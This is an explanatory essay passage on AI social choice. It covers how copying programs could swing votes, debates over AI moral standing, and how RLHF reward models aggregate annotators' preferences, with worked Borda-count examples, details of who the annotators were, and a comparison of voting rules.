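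Suppose 100 people and one program have equal standing and vote on whether to use some land for a park or a data centre. The people all want the park and the program wants the data centre, so the park wins by 100 to 1. The program's owner then copies it 101 times. There are now 102 programs, and the data centre wins by 102 to 100, although nobody has changed their mind. Scaling each voter's utilities to the same range and adding them gives the same result.

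In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people could influence an AI by changing who makes up society, such as through fertility policy or even genocide. Copying software would change who makes up society far faster than raising children. The table compares some remedies.

| Rule | Park | Data centre | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs have no standing | 100 | 0 | This is unjust if a program's claim is as good as a person's |
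| Only minds that existed before the copying count | 100 | 1 | The rule also excludes children born later, unless it makes an exception for them |
| Copies share the original's vote | 100 | 1 | Copies may become very different from one another |
| Programs as a group get 20% of the vote | 80% | 20% | Copying can still decide which program controls the 20% |

Baum says that excluding AIs because they would outvote us is comparable to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority kept the black majority from voting. The comparison is strong if the programs have interests like ours. But someone could mass-produce AIs to win an election, which was not true of black South Africans, and that difference seems relevant too.

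Making copies share a vote addresses this kind of manipulation. But the rule can't apply only to exact copies, because the owner could give each one a different favourite number, as in Yampolskiy's example. It would have to cover everything descended from the original program. After twenty years of separate experiences, two descendants might differ as much as human twins, who each get a full vote. The rule could give descendants full votes after a waiting period, but the owner could then still get the extra votes by waiting.

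A fixed share for each group resembles the US Senate, where every state has two senators whatever its population. A fixed share protects people from being outvoted, but someone has to choose the 20%, and a large population of digital minds could reasonably complain that their share is too low. If a second program preferred the park, the first program's copies would also outvote it within their group.

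Weighting parties by the resources they contribute, as in Oesterheld's bargain, would also make copying pointless, but it is hard to defend as a way of deciding whose interests matter.

All these rules apply after the minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom also recommend planning in advance which kinds of digital minds to create. A limit on copying would avoid some of the hardest choices, but it would have to be widely enforced.

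### AI systems' own claims to be counted

Whether existing AI systems have a claim to be counted is a narrower question than whether any digital mind could have one. Baum describes a range of earlier views. The legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard argued that an AI should have legal standing if it is self-conscious, can interact with others in complex ways and can work for the benefit of a group. Yampolskiy argued that nobody should build machines that deserve rights, and that machines should be "inferior by design".

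AI companies have since taken different positions. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. It said it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status, and presented the change as a precaution that required little effort. In the same month Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that companies should avoid building systems that *seem* conscious. He worried that people would believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship.

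These positions differ less about votes than they may appear to. Letting a model end an abusive conversation protects an interest it might have, but gives it no say in how anyone else should live. Similarly, we take children's interests into account but don't let them vote. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed different rights, which would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. They argue mainly that these rights would give systems with their own goals a reason to trade with people instead of fighting them. This argument depends on what such systems would do, so it could apply to a system that feels nothing.

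Another argument against giving AI systems votes doesn't depend on whether they are conscious. Developers influence what their systems prefer. If a company trained a model to favour light regulation and the model then got a vote, the company would in effect have an extra vote, and it could get millions more by running copies. Parents influence their children's opinions too, but they have less control than developers, who can test a model's answers and retrain it until they like the results.

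A language model may have interests, but its stated preferences are poor evidence of them. Its answers to direct questions can change with the order of the options. Baum suggested that people might be able to infer an AI's ethical views from its source code, but for today's language models this would mean interpreting billions of learned numbers. So even if we decided to count such a system's preferences, we might not know what they were.

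### Fair principles and norms for roles

Some researchers think it is a mistake to try to aggregate preferences. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that AI designers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and that they don't need to identify the true moral theory. He is sceptical that an AI could find such principles just by learning from human behaviour, because people can be wrong about what they ought to do. Someone would also have to decide whether to exclude the behaviour of sociopaths and fundamentalists from the data.

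We could look for fair principles that different moral traditions already share, or ask what principles people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know who they will turn out to be. Both methods require us to choose a population, by deciding which traditions to consult or whom the people behind the veil might turn out to be. For example, someone who might turn out to be a hen would choose very different rules for farming than someone who could only turn out to be human.

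In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) expect many AI systems with different roles. They think each should follow norms that suit its role and that "all relevant stakeholders" have agreed on, and they reject the idea of one powerful AI that serves humanity's combined preferences. They also distinguish judgements about norms from preferences. For example, a patient may want a hospital's AI to move her ahead of sicker patients, while accepting that a good hospital assistant wouldn't do it. An AI that only added up preferences would take account of her wish but not of that judgement.

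Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that preferences combine values with other things, such as social pressure. Someone who ranks her career above her relationships may do so out of ambition or because other people pressure her, and the ranking is the same either way. When two groups disagree about free speech, their rankings also leave out the reasons they could give each other. Edelman and colleagues therefore want models of value that separate what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, from addictions and passing fads. But "most people" is another reference population. A society of paperclip maximisers might not recognise love as a legitimate value, just as most people would probably not recognise a love of paperclips as one.

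Norms for roles make the population easier to choose. The stakeholders in a school's tutoring system are mainly its pupils, their parents and the teachers, who can agree on norms for it without settling what humanity wants. Deciding who is "relevant" is harder when a system affects people who never use it. The stakeholders in a system that screens job applications surely include the applicants, and may also include people who never apply because they have heard it is biased.

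Under an approach based on agreement, an owner may also gain nothing by copying a program. Many contractualists compare individuals' possible objections to a principle rather than adding them up. On this view, 102 identical programs have no stronger objection to the park than one program has.

Who is included matters more when everyone has to agree than when preferences are added up. One mistaken inclusion among billions of people would usually change a sum only slightly, but a single member can block an agreement. A paperclip maximiser could reject any rule that lets people use steel for something else. Contractualists usually avoid this by considering only *reasonable* objections. They then need a standard of reasonableness that rules out the maximiser's objection, which the maximiser will not have agreed to.

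## Whose preferences current AI training collects

Developers often shape a language model's behaviour by paying people to compare its answers and then training it to give the kind they prefer. When a developer says that such a model follows "human preferences", those preferences are mostly those of the people who compared the answers and whoever told them what to look for.

### From comparisons to a trained model

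Researchers call this method *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet, into a model called InstructGPT that follows instructions. They did this in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these examples.
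2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and used the pairs to fit a *reward model*, a second network that gives any answer a score.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from the one produced in step 1.

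In step 3, the reward model replaces the contractors. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as the film rankings, and an answer with score $r$ has a strength of $e^r$. So the predicted probability that someone chooses the first of two answers is 50% if their scores are equal and 73% if the first scores one point higher. The researchers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

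The formula has no variable for who made each choice. If two contractors disagree because they want different things, the reward model treats their disagreement as random error in judging a single underlying quality.

### What pooling does to disagreement

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens to such disagreements. They call anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input *hidden context*. Who is choosing is one example. They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule. With three answers, each person in effect gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last, as the minds with the six rankings did.

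Suppose 60% of the annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. If first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0, X averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points and Y averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Y wins, although 60% of the annotators prefer X to Y.

We can see why from the scores that best fit these comparisons. With Z set at 0, X scores about 1.24 and Y about 1.55.

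| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 60% | 42% |
| X or Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y or Z | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can match all the comparisons. Matching both of X's results would require equal scores for Y and Z, but everyone prefers Y to Z. In the best compromise, Y scores above X, which reverses the result of their comparison.

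If a share $p$ of the annotators hold the first view, X gets $2p$ points and Y gets $p + 2(1 - p) = 2 - p$, so X wins only if $p$ is more than two thirds. When $p$ is 70%, for example, X wins by 1.4 to 1.3. In a team of 40 contractors who each compare every pair, Y wins if 26 of them hold the first view and X wins if 27 do. Whoever recruits the team can therefore decide the outcome without changing anyone's opinion.

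The last training step can then turn a small lead in reward into a large lead in how often the model gives an answer. In an idealised version, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. Suppose the model originally gave X, Y and Z equally often and 60% of annotators hold the first view. With $\beta = 1$, it gives Y 51% of the time and X 38%. With $\beta = 10$, it gives Y about 95% of the time and X, the answer most annotators prefer, only about 5%.

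Y isn't an absurd choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count favours answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that some people love and others reject. In the example, 40% of people rank X last and nobody ranks Y last.

But Y's win depends on Z, which nobody ranks first. If the annotators had compared only X and Y, X would have won by 60% to 40%. Everyone ranks Z directly below Y, so Z could be a clumsier version of the same answer. Voting theorists call such options *clones*. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues warn in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that clones may be common among a chatbot's answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It is meant for answers that people can barely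 tell apart, so it might not help here, where everyone prefers Y to Z. Somebody also has to define how similar two answers are.

Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretend to prefer Z to Y, the totals become 1.2 for X, 1.0 for Z and 0.8 for Y, so their favourite, X, wins.

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer whatever score fits best. Real reward models must score answers they have never seen, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can lead some of them to rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers. Developers may also clean the data by collecting several judgements of each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. This leads to a different voting rule, *Copeland*, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. X then wins with more than half of the annotators, whereas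 the threshold under Borda is two thirds.

### Strength of preference

A comparison also doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one answer to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that, on some common scale, including this information benefits the 20% of users who need it by 10 each and makes the others worse off by 1 each. Including it benefits users by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but the chatbot learns to leave it out because 80% of users prefer answers without it.

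Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only pooled comparisons can always identify the answer with the highest average utility. They don't think developers should simply follow the strongest preferences, since serving a small group with extreme views could be dangerous.

Their method estimates a range of scores for each answer rather than one, so that a wide range can reveal hidden context. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Using the low end of each answer's range as its score reduced this to 13%, and the method remained about as good at recognising helpful answers. The method can show that people disagree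 about an answer, but not who disagrees or whose view should count.

### Who compared the answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to annotate data for InstructGPT, through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It selected them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better and which text was sensitive. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, which made it hard to see where they disagreed.

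Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey about themselves. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, none were 65 or older, and almost nine in ten had a university degree.

In a section called "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model also reflected the preferences of the researchers, who wrote the contractors' instructions, and of OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts. The customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's employees. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have shown that a model can be aligned with a particular group for a particular purpose, not that they had aligned it with the right group.

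Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, looked for signs of such groups in nine early models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They asked the models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls and compared their answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people over 65. A similarity score of 1 meant that a model gave each answer as often as the group did.

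Models that had learned only from internet text were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models with further training, some of it on human feedback, were closer to people who were liberal, educated and well off. The original GPT-3 scored 0.80 for similarity to Americans who earned under $30,000 and 0.78 for those who earned $100,000 or more. text-davinci-003, a later model trained with human feedback, scored 0.69 and 0.71. It was slightly closer to the higher earners, but the bigger change was that it resembled both groups less. It often put over 99% of its probability on one option, such as approving of President Biden, even where the group it most resembled was divided. A strong push towards high-scoring answers could have this effect, as in the example with $\beta = 10$.

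These liberal, educated groups resemble InstructGPT's contractors. The survey of those contractors included no one over 65, a group that all the models represented poorly. But Santurkar and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't show where the opinions came from, because OpenAI hadn't published who annotated data for its commercial models. The researchers' instructions could have had the same effect. The models are also long out of date, and a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from its answers in conversation.

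Later researchers recruited more widely. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to language models and rate their answers, which produced 8,011 conversations. They chose samples in Britain and the United States to match the census, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The participants were still English speakers who do paid tasks online. The British and American samples had 300 people each, so pooling all the ratings equally would give at least 40% of the weight to two countries with about 5% of the world's population. Researchers can use the profiles to choose other weights.

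Developers of the leading models of 2026 publish little about their annotators, so it is hard to say who compares the models' answers. Public data are scarce too. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of models tuned to individual users, still relies on the 2024 conversations because few other datasets have the features it needs.

### Rules that developers write down

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build products on its models, then those of users. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 also distinguishes between the company, businesses and users. Under it, Anthropic's model, Claude, should care about other people its actions affect, but should not take orders from them.

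Outsiders can read a written rule and object to it, but nobody could find the two-thirds threshold by reading a reward model's billions of numbers. However, a few employees, a smaller group than even InstructGPT's 40 contractors, can write a document that governs how a model treats millions of people.

The two methods overlap in practice because annotators work from written instructions. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first when judging answers for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same people could therefore prefer different answers at each stage because the company had changed its criteria.

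Both companies have asked the public about their rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for an AI and vote on one another's proposals. Researchers merged similar proposals, kept those with broad support and trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge answers and compared their judgements with the Model Spec. OpenAI reported that participants mostly agreed with the document, and it revised some passages where they didn't.

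A random sample of a thousand people from the right population is enough to estimate most opinions to within about three percentage points. That isn't precise enough to reliably distinguish 65% support for X from 68%, which fall on opposite sides of the Borda threshold. The companies also kept several decisions for themselves. Anthropic limited its exercise to one country, though people use its models in many, and OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on.

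### Judgements by other AI models

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers also use AI models as judges. Conitzer and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this in its original 2022 work on constitutional AI. A language model revised its own answers to fit principles from a written list, and the researchers used the revised answers for training. Another model was then given some of the principles and two possible answers, and chose one of the answers. The researchers used these choices instead of human choices to train a reward model.

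Whoever wrote the principles influences these choices, and the researchers said they had picked theirs in a fairly ad hoc way. But principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" often conflict, and how the judge settles each conflict depends on its own training. Its choices therefore also reflect the preferences of the people who wrote its training text and of any annotators who rated its earlier answers. If those annotators were mostly young graduates, their views could influence a model they have never seen.

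AI feedback also makes a small group look like a large one. A million judgements from one model are closer to one opinion repeated a million times than to a survey of a million people. Using models from several companies would help less if models' preferences are becoming more alike.

A developer could instead ask a model to judge as particular people would, such as a retired farmer or a nurse in Manila. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as members of a given group, most moved somewhat closer to that group's real opinions but still represented some groups better than others. Newer models may do better, but the people they imitate still have not been asked and can't object if a model gets them wrong.

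### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not its designers notice. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose this rule deliberately, with help from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences.

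The proposal starts with the *stakeholder population*, everyone the system will affect. Since nobody can question all of them, developers could draw a representative sample, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies, or let stakeholders elect representatives. Other people would have to speak for small children and animals. A jury would then rank each set of answers, and developers would combine the jurors' rankings with an explicit voting rule before training a reward model.

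The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of jury. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options, and three respectable rules pick three different winners:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the majority for each pair. These majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the method ignores the narrowest one, A's over B, and picks B. Arrow's theorem implies that no rule avoids every such difficulty.

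Some rules for combining ratings are harder to manipulate than others. Suppose three people would honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6. If the developer uses the average, the first person can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but if the developer uses the median, the result stays at 6.

Another proposal is to train a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, and then combine its predictions for a simulated population. This could correct for a pool with too many young graduates. But it works only if the pool includes enough people of each kind to learn from, and a pool like InstructGPT's might have nobody over 65. Someone must also choose the characteristics, and a simulated population that matches the real one in age and income could still differ greatly from it in religious views.

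Halpern and colleagues discuss *maximal lotteries*, which handle cycles by choosing an answer at random. The probabilities are set so that no other answer or mixture of answers beats the lottery on average in pairwise comparisons. If three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, the lottery chooses each answer a third of the time. But if one answer beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always chooses that answer. In the example with X, Y and Z, it would always choose X, even if the first group had only 51% of the annotators.

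They also report that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split between strong opposing views. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is.

These proposals all combine people's preferences into one system, but developers could also train several systems. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who split up for dinner so that a minority doesn't have to eat somewhere they hate. Developers could define the groups in advance, for example by country, or collect everyone's judgements and look for clusters. In the example with X, Y and Z, one model would give X and the other Y, and everyone would get their favourite answer. If each user has a personal model, the reference population for that model is one person.

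Separate models require someone to define the groups. A model for a whole country might serve the majority and ignore everyone else, and groups based on similar answers depend on which questions people answered. Separate models also suit some questions much better than others. Two groups can have chatbots with different senses of humour without bothering each other, but if one group's model helps its users harass the other group, having their own model doesn't help the victims. A government that needs a single system for all its citizens can't use separate models either. In such cases, the groups need common rules, and someone has to decide who takes part in making them.
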